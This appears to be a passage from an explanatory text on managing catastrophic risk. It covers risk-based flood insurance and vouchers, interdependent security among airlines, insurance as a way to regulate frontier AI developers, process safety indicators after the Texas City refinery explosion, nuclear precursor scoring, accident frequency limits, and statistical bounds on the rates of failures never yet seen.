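Suppose she can spend $10,000 on flood protection. The chance of a flood is 1 in 100 each year, and the work would reduce the damage by $100,000. Her expected loss falls by $1,000 a year, so the insurer can take $1,000 off her premium. Kunreuther and Heal (2012), in *Managing Catastrophic Risk*, give a rule for deciding whether an investment like this is worthwhile:

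C < Σ βᵗpB, for t = 1 to T

C is the cost today, p is the yearly chance of a disaster, B is the damage avoided and T is the number of years the protection lasts. The factor β makes later benefits count for less. If she could earn 5% a year on her money elsewhere, β is 1/1.05. The value of the discounts then depends on how far ahead she looks:

| Years she considers | Value of the discounts today |
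|---|---|
| 2 | $1,859 |
| 5 | $4,329 |
| 10 | $7,722 |
| 15 | $10,380 |
| 20 | $12,462 |

If the protection lasts 20 years, the work is worth about $2,460 more than its $10,000 cost. But some homeowners don't have the money. Others will turn it down because they think only two years ahead, or because they expect to move in five years and doubt that a buyer would pay extra for the protection.

A loan solves most of this. At 5% over 20 years, she would repay about $802 a year and save $1,000 a year on her premium, leaving her $198 better off from the first year. Over ten years, though, the repayments would be $1,295 a year, and she would be worse off until she had paid off the loan. If she sells the house, the buyer should take over the loan along with the lower premium.

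The arrangement also fails if the premium doesn't reflect the risk. If the government holds premiums at half the fair level, the discount is only $500 a year, which is worth about $6,230 over 20 years. She would then be right to refuse to spend $10,000 on the work, even though it prevents more damage than it costs.

Kunreuther gives the example of a coastal house three feet below the official flood level. Raising it to one foot above that level costs $25,000 and cuts its risk-based premium from $4,000 a year to $520. A 15-year loan at 2¾% to cover this costs about $2,040 a year, so the owner saves about $1,440 a year.

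### The rest of the programme

Risk-based premiums would be very expensive for some people. Kunreuther's second principle is that public funds should help them pay, without changing the premium itself. He would give vouchers to people on low incomes who already live in dangerous areas, while anyone who moved there later would pay the full premium.

Suppose the owner of the coastal house can afford only $1,000 a year, and a voucher pays the rest of her $4,000 premium. If she raises the house, her voucher shrinks and most of the saving goes to the government, so she has little reason to borrow $25,000 for the work. Kunreuther proposes that the voucher also help pay the loan, and that she receive it only if she does the work. The premium and loan together come to $2,560 a year, so the voucher falls from $3,000 to $1,560. The owner pays the same as before, taxpayers save $1,440 a year, and the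 house is less likely to flood.

He also wanted insurance contracts to last several years, because many people drop their cover when no disaster happens. Of the 841,000 flood policies that Americans took out in 2001, 73% were still in force a year later, 49% after two years and 20% after eight. Under his plan, the policy would stay with the house for three to five years at a stable premium, and an owner who cancelled early would pay a penalty. In an online experiment, most people preferred a two-year hurricane policy to a one-year policy, even when the two-year policy cost more than the expected loss. Insurers have been less keen because they fear that regulators will hold down their premiums, and they can't be sure what capital will cost or how the risk will change.

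Some owners won't respond to any of these incentives, so Kunreuther also proposed well-enforced building codes. After Hurricane Andrew in 1992, coastal areas of Florida began to enforce stricter rules on wind resistance. When Hurricane Charley struck in 2004, homes that met the standards enforced from 1996 had 60% fewer claims than older homes, and the average claim on a damaged home was about $20,000 lower. Part of this difference may be because the newer homes' roofs had had less time to wear out.

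For the largest losses, Kunreuther and his colleagues proposed layers of cover. In the 1993 version, the owner pays the first part of any loss, which gives her a reason to take care. Private insurers pay the next part, alone or in a pool. The government pays for losses above a limit, such as $10 billion for an earthquake, and charges fees for this protection. Knowing the most they can lose makes it easier for insurers to offer cover at a reasonable price.

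American terrorism insurance has a similar structure. Insurers cut back terrorism coverage in 2001, and Congress created a federal backstop the following year. Under the rules in force in 2015, taxpayers would pay nothing until commercial losses from an attack exceeded $60 billion.

Investors can take on some of the risk by buying *catastrophe bonds*, which pay a high rate of interest, but they lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster occurs. Some bonds pay out when a physical measurement passes a set level. The money can then arrive within weeks, but the amount may be much more or less than the cost of the damage.

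### What happened to flood insurance

The National Flood Insurance Program is the best test of these ideas, because Congress has tried both subsidised and risk-based premiums. Congress created the programme in 1968, after private insurers decided they couldn't cover floods. Owners of new buildings paid premiums that reflected their risk, while owners of existing buildings paid much less. Few owners of existing buildings bought insurance even at the subsidised price. In 1973, Congress made flood insurance compulsory for properties with federally backed mortgages.

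By January 2015 the programme had more than 5.2 million policies and had borrowed nearly $27 billion from the Treasury to pay claims from four hurricane seasons. One disaster on the scale of Katrina could put even a well-priced programme into debt, so the borrowing doesn't prove that premiums were too low. But a programme that charges many customers less than their expected losses will have trouble repaying what it borrows.

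In July 2012, Congress put Kunreuther's first principle into law with the Biggert–Waters Act, which removed some of the subsidies and moved premiums towards the actual risk. Homeowners protested that they couldn't afford the increases and that the new flood maps exaggerated their danger. In March 2014, Congress delayed the change until officials had dealt with affordability. The Federal Emergency Management Agency, which runs the programme, returned to the principle in October 2021, when it began to price new policies by the risk to each property under a system called Risk Rating 2.0.

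Congress had started to raise premiums before it had a working plan to help people pay them. Kunreuther had asked for the two to be done together, so the reversal supports his second principle. The reversal also raises a serious objection to the programme as a whole, because identifiable homeowners pay the costs immediately while the benefits arrive years later. Elected officials have the same short time horizons as their voters. Kunreuther and Heal call the officials' reluctance to act "NIMTOF", for "not in my term of office".

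State regulators face similar pressure. In December 2008, State Farm asked Florida for permission to raise home insurance premiums by 67%. The regulator refused, and the company announced it would stop offering home insurance in the state. Citizens, a state-funded insurer that charged subsidised rates in dangerous areas, became the largest provider of wind cover for Florida homes. Kunreuther objects that the subsidised rates encourage people to build where hurricanes do the most damage, and that other homeowners will probably have to pay if Citizens runs out of money.

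Kunreuther's own research raises another difficulty. If homeowners ignore small probabilities, many will go without insurance even at a fair premium, and a discount won't influence people who have no policy. California shows how easily homeowners go without cover. Insurers withdrew after the 1994 Northridge earthquake, and the state set up its own earthquake insurer, with higher premiums in many areas and a 15% deductible. A family with a house insured for $200,000 would receive nothing unless the damage exceeded $30,000. By 2015, only 10% of homeowners in the state's earthquake zones had cover.

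Kunreuther accepts that governments should consider making catastrophe insurance compulsory, because people might want it if they judged the risk correctly. Much of his programme depends on compulsory insurance because, although discounts, vouchers and long contracts can make insurance more useful, a large share of the people at risk have never bought it voluntarily.

### When safety depends on the neighbours

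In the examples so far, the homeowner who pays for protection gets the benefit. On 21 December 1988, a bomb destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland. Terrorists had checked the bag containing it onto another airline's flight in Malta, and it reached the Pan Am plane in London by way of Frankfurt. Nobody inspected it at either airport. Pan Am could have screened every bag its own passengers checked in and still lost the plane, because this bag came from another airline.

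Kunreuther and Heal model this problem in *Interdependent Security* (2002), published in the *Journal of Risk and Uncertainty* in 2003. Two identical airlines each decide whether to screen the bags they check in. Without screening, an airline has probability p of losing a plane to one of its own bags. Screening costs c and removes that danger. An airline that doesn't screen also has probability q of passing a bomb to the other airline, which has no time to check transferred bags. A bombing costs L, and a second bomb adds nothing to the damage.

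If the other airline screens, the choice is easy. Screening costs c and not screening costs pL on average, so an airline should screen if:

c < pL

If the other airline doesn't screen, an airline that screens pays c and still faces an expected loss of qL from transferred bags. An airline that doesn't screen faces pL from its own bags and, if none of those explodes, qL from the other airline's. It should therefore screen if:

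c + qL < pL + (1 − p)qL

This simplifies to:

c < p(1 − q)L

The limit is lower because a transferred bomb may destroy the plane anyway, in which case screening has saved nothing.

Kunreuther and Heal use p = 0.2, q = 0.1, L = 1,000 and c = 185. The probabilities are far too high for real flights, but they make the arithmetic easy. The limits are 200 if the other airline screens and 180 if it doesn't. The expected costs are as follows, with the first airline's cost first:

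| | Second airline screens | Second airline doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| First airline screens | 185, 185 | 285, 200 |
| First airline doesn't | 200, 285 | 280, 280 |

If both airlines screen, neither wants to stop, because stopping would raise its cost from 185 to 200. If neither screens, neither wants to start, because starting would raise its cost from 280 to 285. Both outcomes are *Nash equilibria*, meaning neither airline can do better by changing its decision alone. Each airline would save 95 if both started screening, but neither will start first unless it expects the other to follow.

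With three airlines, persuading one to screen bags can be enough to make the other two screen as well. Suppose none of them screens and an unscreened bomb is equally likely to reach either of the other two. An airline should then pay at most 180.5 for screening, so none wants to start at a cost of 185. If a regulator persuades one airline to screen, the limit for the other two rises to 190 and both will find screening worthwhile, an effect called *tipping*. The first airline would lose only 4.5 by screening alone, so a subsidy of 5 would persuade it. Once all three screen, each airline's expected cost falls from 278 to 185. Heal and Kunreuther work out the smallest group that can tip everyone else in *Interdependent Security*, a later paper with a more general model.

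Tipping works only if the cost of screening is in the right range. Suppose screening costs 250 in the two-airline example. Each airline's cost would be 250 if both screened, instead of 280 if neither did. But if one screens, the other can save 50 by not screening. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so neither airline will screen voluntarily, even if the other does. Getting both to screen takes a binding rule, a fine or a subsidy.

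For very rare events, the prisoner's dilemma is probably more important than tipping. Both equilibria exist only when the cost of protection is between p(1 − q)L and pL, a range whose width is a fraction q of pL. If q is 1 in 10,000, the cost has to be within 0.01% of pL for tipping to matter. The range of costs that gives the airlines a prisoner's dilemma can still be wide.

Tipping matters more where problems spread easily, as on a computer network. Suppose each unprotected computer has a 10% chance of infecting any other, independently of the rest, and keep the other numbers the same. An owner should pay up to 200 for protection if everyone else has it, but only about 70 if ten others are unprotected and about 1 if 50 are. With enough unprotected computers on the network, protecting one is almost worthless to its owner.

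Kunreuther and Heal suggest that an industry association could solve the baggage problem by requiring every member to screen its bags and to refuse transfers from airlines that don't. They warn in an earlier draft that insurance won't necessarily produce an efficient outcome. An insurer that covers only one airline gains nothing when that airline's screening protects a competitor, so it has no reason to offer a discount for that protection, but an insurer that covered both airlines would.

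### Can insurers discipline AI developers?

Trout (2025) asks in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* whether insurers could do for frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable models, what the factory mutuals did for mills. Insurance would have to make these companies more careful overall, despite moral hazard. Trout calls this a *net regulatory effect*. Insurers can produce it by inspecting their customers, charging them according to risk, requiring safety practices or paying for safety research.

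He argues that insurance can help most when something else is already making companies careless. One cause of carelessness is that a company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a developer has $10 billion and faces a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but its own expected loss is only $10 million, so it has no financial reason to spend more than $10 million a year to remove the danger. If the law required it to insure the full $100 billion, a fair premium would be at least $100 million, and the developer would gain by spending up to that amount to remove the danger.

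Trout finds other causes in the AI industry. Developers are racing for market share, competitors benefit from the safety research that one company pays for, and founders tend to be overconfident. He also expects that one company's disaster could damage the whole industry's reputation, as the Three Mile Island reactor accident damaged nuclear power's. This resembles the airlines' problem, because a careful developer would still suffer from a careless one's accident.

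He expects less benefit for faulty products and small accidents, because customers already punish companies for those.

Catastrophic AI risk meets neither of Kunreuther's conditions well. Insurers have no record of such catastrophes from which to estimate a probability, and they would struggle to tell which developer is safer. Losses could also be highly correlated if thousands of businesses use the same model. The 1993 survey suggests that insurers would respond to this combination by charging several times the expected loss or refusing cover.

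Insurers have been moving both to exclude AI losses and to cover them. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional wording that lets insurers exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies. Armilla began offering cover through Lloyd's of London in 2025 for losses from AI tools that perform badly. Insurers should learn a good deal about frequent, moderate failures from claims on policies like Armilla's, but they will learn much less about a catastrophe that has never happened.

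Trout doesn't expect the market to solve this alone. He proposes that governments require the major developers to insure against catastrophic risks, which ordinary policies usually exclude. A single specialised insurer would cover all of them, and ideally they would own it together as a mutual. It couldn't gain customers by underpricing the risk, as competing insurers have sometimes done, and it would benefit whenever one developer's precautions protected another. He would also bar a developer from using an insurer that it owns and that covers nobody else, because the loss would then stay within the company.

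Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in AI insurance, although it didn't fund the research. His argument is about incentives, and nobody has tested such a scheme on AI developers. Critics of regulation by insurance point to cases where insurers encouraged customers to tick boxes or hide information rather than become safer.

A mutual would also be hard to start voluntarily. Kunreuther and colleagues noted in 1993 that each potential member tends to think it is the safest and doesn't want to share losses with the others. A legal requirement could overcome this, but the insurer would still have to decide which developers were more dangerous and charge them more.

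The policy would also need a limit, because no insurer is likely to promise $100 billion to one developer. If the limit were $20 billion, a fair premium would reflect at most a fifth of the expected harm in the example, and victims or taxpayers would bear much of the rest. The government could insure the next layer of losses, as Kunreuther proposed for earthquakes, but it would have to charge riskier developers more.

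When Kunreuther and Heal described American nuclear insurance in 2012, private insurers covered the first $300 million of damage from an accident and an industry pool covered roughly the next $10 billion. The government's liability beyond that was large but undefined. Premiums didn't depend on how safe each plant was, so the companies that ran the plants had little financial reason to make them safer.

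## What did dangerous industries learn about counting severe accidents?

Insurers can reward safer plants only if they can tell which plants are safer. Oil companies and their regulators used to judge safety largely by how often workers got hurt. In 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, showed that a plant with a very low injury rate could still be close to disaster.

### The Texas City explosion

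On 23 March 2005, operators were restarting a BP refinery unit after maintenance. They pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for more than three hours without draining any. The gauge showed the liquid level falling while the tower overfilled, and a separate alarm failed to sound. Liquid shot out of a nearby stack, evaporated and caught fire, probably when an idling truck backfired. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), 15 people died, 180 were injured, and losses exceeded $1.5 billion. All the dead were contractors working in or near temporary trailers that BP had placed close to the stack.

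Eight months earlier, the refinery's managers had told a visiting BP executive that their rate of recordable injuries was the "best ever". A recordable injury is, roughly, one that needs more than first aid, and the rate is the number of such injuries per 100 full-time workers in a year:

injury rate = recordable injuries × 200,000 / hours worked

The 200,000 is the number of hours 100 people work in a year, at 2,000 hours each. The official American rate leaves out deaths. BP included them but counted a death the same as any other injury.

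Other figures were getting worse. After the accident, BP set up the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker Panel after its chairman, former Secretary of State James Baker. Its members included Isadore Rosenthal, a researcher at the Wharton centre that Kunreuther had co-founded. The panel found that material escaped from the refinery's pipes and tanks 399 times in 2002, 493 times in 2003 and 607 times in 2004. Meanwhile, the recordable injury rate across BP's refining and marketing business fell by 12% between 2002 and 2003.

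The Baker Panel concluded that BP had mistaken falling injury rates for evidence of good *process safety*, which means preventing leaks, fires and explosions. *Personal safety* covers accidents such as slips, falls and car crashes, which usually hurt one person at a time. A company can get better at one while getting worse at the other.

The mistake affected BP's decisions. The Chemical Safety Board reports that senior executives considered intervening at the Texas City refinery but held back because injury rates had improved. The injury rate was also the only safety measure in the refinery's bonus scheme for 2003 and 2004, counting for 10% of the bonus, while cost measures counted for 50%. Three workers died at the refinery in 2004, and BP raised the site's bonuses anyway. The federal workplace safety agency made a similar mistake by concentrating its inspections on sites with high injury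 rates.

A calculation shows why the injury rate gave no warning. Suppose a refinery with 2,000 workers has 20 recordable injuries a year, a rate of 1.0 per 100 workers. Corrosion then raises the yearly chance of an explosion from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. An explosion is now ten times as likely, but there is still a 99% chance that the year will pass without one and the injury rate will stay at 1.0.

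Some people at Texas City understood this. In August 2004, the refinery's process safety manager told his colleagues that the site accounted for over 90% of BP's refining losses from process accidents that year. He said such accidents were easy to ignore because they were infrequent. Kunreuther had found much the same problem among homeowners on flood plains. Workers told consultants that managers were "too worried about seat belts" and not worried enough about a catastrophe.

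BP could have learned this earlier from three incidents at its Grangemouth complex in Scotland in 2000, after which British investigators criticised its reliance on injury figures. The habit continued after Texas City. When a steelworkers' union reported that conditions like those at Texas City were widespread in American refineries, an adviser at the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association, disputed the claim. Safety+Health's *A 'significant and disturbing trend'* reports his reply that refineries had 1.1 recordable injuries per 100 workers in 2008, compared with 5 in manufacturing as a whole.

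### Heinrich's triangle

The idea that fewer small injuries mean fewer disasters goes back to Herbert Heinrich, who worked for the Travelers Insurance Company. In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), he estimated that for every accident that caused a major injury, 29 caused minor injuries and 300 caused none. Safety managers drew this as a triangle with the major injury at the top, and many concluded that reducing the less serious accidents at the base would also reduce major injuries.

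Heinrich's original records have not survived, so nobody can check his numbers. He was also describing 330 similar accidents to the same person, which is a narrower claim than the one people remember. In 1969, Frank Bird used about 1.75 million accident reports to calculate a different ratio of one serious injury to 10 minor injuries, 30 cases of property damage and 600 near misses.

Even when the triangle describes past accidents correctly, it can be a poor guide to preventing future ones. Suppose a company's workers suffer 1,000 injuries a year from trips, 1 in 10,000 of them fatal, and 10 a year from chemical releases, 1 in 20 of them fatal. The company should expect 0.6 deaths a year.

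| What the company does | Injuries per year | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,010 | 0.60 |
| Halves the trips | 510 | 0.55 |
| Halves the releases | 1,005 | 0.35 |

Halving the number of releases cuts deaths by 42% but barely changes the injury count, while halving the number of trips cuts injuries by half and deaths by only 8%.

National figures fit this pattern. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, recordable injuries in private industry fell from 3.6 per 100 full-time workers in 2009 to 2.8 in 2019. The rate of fatal injuries was 3.5 per 100,000 workers in both years. Some of the fall in minor injuries may be due to less reporting, since a sprained wrist is much easier to leave out of the records than a death. A 2011 study of seven large companies by the consultancies BST and Mercer ORC suggests another reason the two rates diverged, which is that only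 about 21% of the injuries examined could realistically have killed or permanently disabled someone.

Good evidence also supports Heinrich. Yorio and Moore (2018) studied more than 25,000 American mining establishments and found that a death was more likely at sites where less severe injuries were more common. Poor supervision or worn equipment could cause both. But a measure aimed only at less severe injuries, such as better gloves, might reduce hand injuries without preventing deaths.

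Small events are most useful as warnings when they share a cause with severe ones. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water. They found the open valve after about 20 minutes, and the reactor was running at low power, so the fuel wasn't damaged. Eighteen months later, a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the operators made the same mistake, and about half the core melted.

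Texas City had warnings of this kind too. The Chemical Safety Board found eight earlier releases from the same stack. In the five years before the explosion, the liquid rose above the range of the gauge in more than three-quarters of the tower's start-ups. Counting high liquid levels would have produced plenty of data, almost none of which would have appeared in the injury rate.

### Counting releases instead of injuries

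The Chemical Safety Board asked the industry to develop better indicators. The Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), an engineering body, had published a set of definitions in December 2007. According to CCPS's *Process Safety Metrics*, these became the basis for the American Petroleum Institute's *Recommended Practice 754*, issued in April 2010. The standard sorts indicators into four tiers. Companies can report the top two publicly and use the lower two inside each plant.

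Tiers 1 and 2 count releases that do harm or exceed a set quantity. The American Petroleum Institute's *Guide to Reporting Process Safety Events* (2022) gives the thresholds, and a release has to pass only one of them to count:

| Result of the release | Tier 1 | Tier 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to a worker | Death, or an injury that causes a day off work | Any other recordable injury |
| Harm to the public | Death, hospital admission, or an official evacuation or order to stay indoors | Not used |
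| Fire or explosion damage | $100,000 or more | $2,500 or more |
| Flammable gas escaping outdoors within an hour | 500 kg or more | 50 kg or more |
| The most toxic materials escaping outdoors within an hour | 5 kg or more | 0.5 kg or more |

The measure counts an escape of half a tonne of gas even if the gas drifts away harmlessly, so it includes many near misses that an injury rate would leave out. It doesn't count a worker's fall on the stairs unless the fall is connected with a release.

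The Tier 1 rate is the number of events per 200,000 hours worked. The American Petroleum Institute chose hours partly because companies already had the figures. Hours are a rough measure of exposure, since a refinery's danger depends more on what it processes and how often it starts up and shuts down than on how many people work there. If a company cuts its staff but has the same number of releases, its rate rises. The guide excludes hours from major construction projects because they would make the rate look too low.

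One refinery's Tier 1 count is also too small to be very informative. A plant that averages one event every two years has a 61% chance of recording none in a given year, and a plant twice as safe has a 78% chance. A year with no events therefore does little to distinguish them. Pooled figures for a large company or the whole industry are more reliable.

A plain count has the same weakness as an average error rate. An explosion that kills 15 people and a small leak that keeps one worker at home for a day each count as one Tier 1 event. The standard includes an optional severity weighting, in which an event can score 1, 3, 9 or 27 points in each of several categories, including injuries and damage. But harm can increase much faster than these weights, since the worst explosion scores at most 27 times as much as the mildest event in a given category.

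The lower tiers are meant to give earlier warning. Tier 3 counts challenges to the safety systems, such as a tank exceeding its safe level or a relief valve opening. Tier 4 covers routine work such as training and maintenance, as the software vendor iFactory also describes in its guide, *Process Safety Leading Indicators API RP 754 Tier 1 to 4*. At Texas City, each start-up that pushed the tower above its safe level would have been a Tier 3 event, and overdue inspections would have belonged in Tier 4.

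Lower-tier figures are harder to compare between plants. The Baker Panel found that some BP refineries counted each overdue inspection point on a pipe, while others counted a whole piping system as one overdue inspection. A system could contain hundreds or thousands of points, so a refinery with a higher count didn't necessarily have more neglected pipes.

### How close did the reactor come?

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission counts warnings and also estimates how close each one came to disaster. Its accident sequence precursor programme began in 1979, after a review of the Reactor Safety Study recommended making more use of operating experience. For each event, analysts calculate the *conditional core-damage probability*, the chance that the reactor core would have been damaged given what had already gone wrong.

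Analysts start with a model of the plant that sets out the combinations of failures that could damage the core. They set the probability of failure to 1 for everything that failed. Equipment that worked keeps its usual probability of failure, because it could have failed that day too. Then they recalculate the chance of core damage.

In a simplified, made-up example, a storm cuts off a plant's outside electricity. The plant has two emergency diesel generators, and each has a 2% chance of failing. If both fail, the operators have a 5% chance of not restoring power in time to save the core. Suppose one generator fails and the other works. The conditional probability is:

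1 (power lost) × 1 (first generator failed) × 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001

One generator had failed, and if the other had failed too, the plant would have relied entirely on the operators. The event therefore scores 0.02 × 0.05, or 1 in 1,000. If neither generator had failed, the score would have been 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.05, or 1 in 50,000.

This assumes that the generators fail independently. If the first stopped because of dirty fuel and both drew on the same tank, the second might have had a 20% chance of failing, which would make the score 1 in 100. As with the insurers' correlated losses, a shared cause can matter more than the reliability of any single part.

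The method also works for faults that nobody needed to discover the hard way. Suppose one generator is broken for a month, during which the plant has a 1 in 300 chance of losing outside power. The analysts multiply that chance by the increase in the probability of core damage:

1/300 × (0.001 − 0.00002) ≈ 0.0000033

That is about 3 in a million. The commission calls an event a precursor if it scores at least 1 in a million, and a significant precursor if it scores at least 1 in 1,000. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse discovered that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. Nobody was hurt and no coolant burst out, but the commission estimated that the damage had raised the probability of core damage by about 6 in 1,000.

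The scores help analysts decide which events deserve attention, but they are estimates from a model. If the model leaves out a path to an accident, an event on that path will score too low. Analysts also have to be careful about adding up the scores to estimate how often reactors will melt down, because the plant models may already include the failures that the events represent.

### Near misses in chemical plants

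Chemical plants vary more than reactors, and few have such detailed models. Phimister, Oktem, Kleindorfer and Kunreuther (2003) studied how these plants learn from near misses, in *Near-Miss Incident Management in the Chemical Process Industry*. They interviewed more than 100 people at 20 chemical and pharmaceutical sites and divided the work into seven stages. Someone has to:

1. recognise the near miss
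2. report it
3. decide how important it is and send it to the right people
4. find its causes
5. choose a remedy
6. tell everyone who needs to know
7. check that the remedy is in place

A near miss is of little use to a plant unless it gets through all seven stages. If each stage works 80% of the time, independently of the others, only about 21% of near misses will lead to a completed remedy. A company could have excellent investigators and still learn little if its operators don't report near misses.

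Texas City had trouble both reporting problems and acting on them. Operators didn't report the high levels in the tower. The Chemical Safety Board found that three of the eight earlier releases from the stack weren't in any BP database and only two led to a safety investigation. At the end of 2004, the refinery had completed 33% of the actions that its process safety investigations had recommended.

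Phimister and his colleagues favoured a broad definition of a near miss, which included unsafe conditions as well as events. With a broad definition, a plant finds more problems but also receives more reports of minor hazards, such as loose handrails. The third stage matters so much because a plant that investigates every report equally will run out of time for the ones that could have killed 15 people.

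### How rare is rare enough?

Indicators can show that a plant is getting more dangerous, but engineers designing something new also need to know how safe to make it. Several industries set a maximum frequency for each class of severity, so that worse failures have to be rarer. For large passenger aircraft, the usual limits are:

| Class of failure | What it could do | Limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
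| Minor | Slightly increase the crew's workload | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly reduce safety margins | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Seriously injure or kill a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Kill many people, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

Regulators derived the one-in-a-billion figure from accident records, which showed about one serious accident per million flight hours, with roughly a tenth of these caused by failures in the aircraft's systems. They wanted new designs to do no worse, so they set a limit of one per 10 million flight hours for serious accidents from all system failures combined. They assumed that an aircraft had about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions and divided the limit equally among them, which gave one in a billion per flight hour for each.

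The 100 was a convenient guess, and a modern aircraft may have more. The limit is also per flight hour, so it doesn't tighten as people fly more. If all 100 conditions were at their limits, a fleet that flew 50 million hours a year would average five such accidents annually. A manufacturer can't check the figure through test flights, because a billion hours would take one aircraft about 114,000 years. Engineers have to calculate it from the failure rates of the parts and how those failures can combine.

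A mistake about severity can be worse than a mistake about probability. When Boeing designed the 737 MAX, it classed unintended activation of MCAS, a flight-control program, as "major" in normal flight because it expected pilots to recognise and correct the problem quickly. The allowed probability of a major failure is 10,000 times that of a catastrophic one. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and faulty readings activated it in two crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019.

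Factories use a related system, *safety integrity levels*, which comes from the international standard IEC 61508. For a protective device that rarely has to act, level 1 allows it to fail at up to 1 in 10 demands. Each higher level divides this by ten, so level 4 allows at most 1 in 10,000. To find the level they need, engineers divide the accident frequency they will tolerate by how often the device has to act:

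allowed chance of failure = tolerated accidents per year / demands per year

The tower at Texas City had no automatic shut-off for high liquid levels. Suppose a tower without one would overflow once in 10 years, and the company will tolerate an overflow once in 50,000 years. A shut-off can then fail on no more than 1 in 5,000 demands, which requires level 3. If the company will tolerate an overflow once in 5,000 years, level 2 is enough. The standard doesn't say which frequency is acceptable, so two companies can follow it correctly and buy very different equipment.

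Some governments limit accidents by the number of people they could kill. Analysts plot the yearly frequency F of accidents that kill N or more people, which is an exceedance curve for deaths, and the regulator draws a line that the curve shouldn't cross. The Dutch guideline for industrial sites, which starts at 10 deaths, is:

F ≤ 0.001 / N²

Under the Dutch government's risk limits, an accident that kills 10 or more people should happen no more than once in 100,000 years, and one that kills 100 or more no more than once in 10 million years. The allowed frequency falls a hundredfold when the number of deaths rises tenfold because the government wanted the limits to reflect people's special aversion to large disasters.

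In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's Health and Safety Executive called an accident that kills 50 or more people intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. It based the figure on an earlier study of Canvey Island, a cluster of oil and chemical sites on the Thames, and on the level of risk that the authorities had accepted there. The Dutch formula gives once in 2.5 million years for the same number of deaths. The gap is somewhat smaller in practice, because British companies must also reduce risks below the limit wherever it is reasonably practicable. Still, the difference shows how much such limits depend on politics and precedent.

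These lines also have technical problems. Evans and Verlander (1997) argued that judging a whole curve by whether it crosses a line can lead to inconsistent decisions. The result can depend on what counts as a site. Suppose two identical units each have a 1 in 150,000 chance per year of an accident that kills 10 people. Both pass the Dutch test if they are on separate sites, but they fail if they share a site, because the combined chance is then 1 in 75,000. The expected number of deaths is the same in both cases.

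A line also can't limit a danger that was left off the curve. BP plotted its own accident frequencies against deaths and required sites to report any risk above a set line to the group. The Baker Panel notes that when Texas City assessed its major accident risks in 2003, its list of the top 80 left out the unit that exploded two years later.

### When the count becomes a target

All these measures depend on people admitting that something went wrong. Eight days before the explosion, a business plan at Texas City warned that the site was "not reporting all incidents in fear of consequences". Managers had recently introduced a stricter policy of punishing people who broke safety rules, and workers told consultants that they felt blamed when they got hurt.

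If a whole crew loses a bonus when one person reports an injury, that person will also be under pressure to say nothing. A supervisor can keep an injury out of the lost-time figures by giving the worker a desk job for a few days. The Baker Panel warned that when injuries are the only measure, companies may "manage the numbers" instead of the danger.

But taking a measure out of the bonus scheme can also do harm. Texas City completed 95% of its process safety actions on time in 2002 and only 79% in 2004. Its process safety manager said the rate had fallen since the company dropped the measure from its bonus formula in 2003. Managers could reasonably reward completed repairs, as long as someone checks them, without rewarding low numbers of near-miss reports, since a drop in reports may mean that the plant is safer or that workers have stopped reporting near misses.

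Precise definitions make some kinds of cheating harder. The American Petroleum Institute specifies which repair costs count towards the $100,000 threshold, so a manager can't as easily argue that a fire cost too little to report. An official evacuation is even harder to hide. These rules work best for larger events, which leave physical evidence, and much less well for an alarm that one operator noticed and silenced.

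Since 1976, American pilots and controllers have been able to report their mistakes confidentially to NASA, which removes their names before sharing what it learns. If a pilot broke a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days, the aviation regulator will usually waive the penalty, though accidents and crimes don't qualify. NASA receives a great many reports, but it can't use them to calculate how often each kind of mistake happens, because people choose what to send in.

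## How can one estimate the rate of a failure that has never been seen?

Even a company that records every accident may have no severe ones to count. A record with no severe accidents still provides some evidence about their rate, and how much it provides depends on the exposure.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system completes n independent trials without failing. If its chance of failure in each trial is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher p is, the luckier the system must have been. Statisticians usually look for the value of p at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

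(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a system completes n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. A system with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of completing all the trials without a failure. This shortcut is called the *rule of three*, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

Three million trials without a failure therefore put the upper bound on the failure rate at about one in a million. A system with that rate would still fail about 1,000 times in a billion uses. The trial results are also consistent with a true rate of zero.

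If system B in the earlier example completed 10,000 tasks without a failure, an evaluator could conclude only that its failure rate is probably below 3 in 10,000. At $10 million per failure, the expected loss could still be as high as $3,000 per task, when the true figure is $10.

A more cautious company could require 99% confidence, which raises the bound to 4.6/n. A single failure during the trials raises the 95% bound to about 4.7/n, so the company would need 4.7 million trials, instead of three million with no failures, to support a bound of one in a million.

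### Why testing can't certify the safest software

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA applied this kind of arithmetic to an aircraft control program with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. On average, such a program would run for about 10 billion hours before it failed. Engineers running 10,000 copies at once should expect to wait 114 years for the first failure.

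Engineers fix bugs as they find them, and Butler and Finelli tested whether extrapolating from this improvement would let engineers reach the target sooner. They used data from an earlier experiment, in which removing bugs from one program cut its chance of failing on each input from 98% to 0.08%. If the improvement continued at the same pace, the testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

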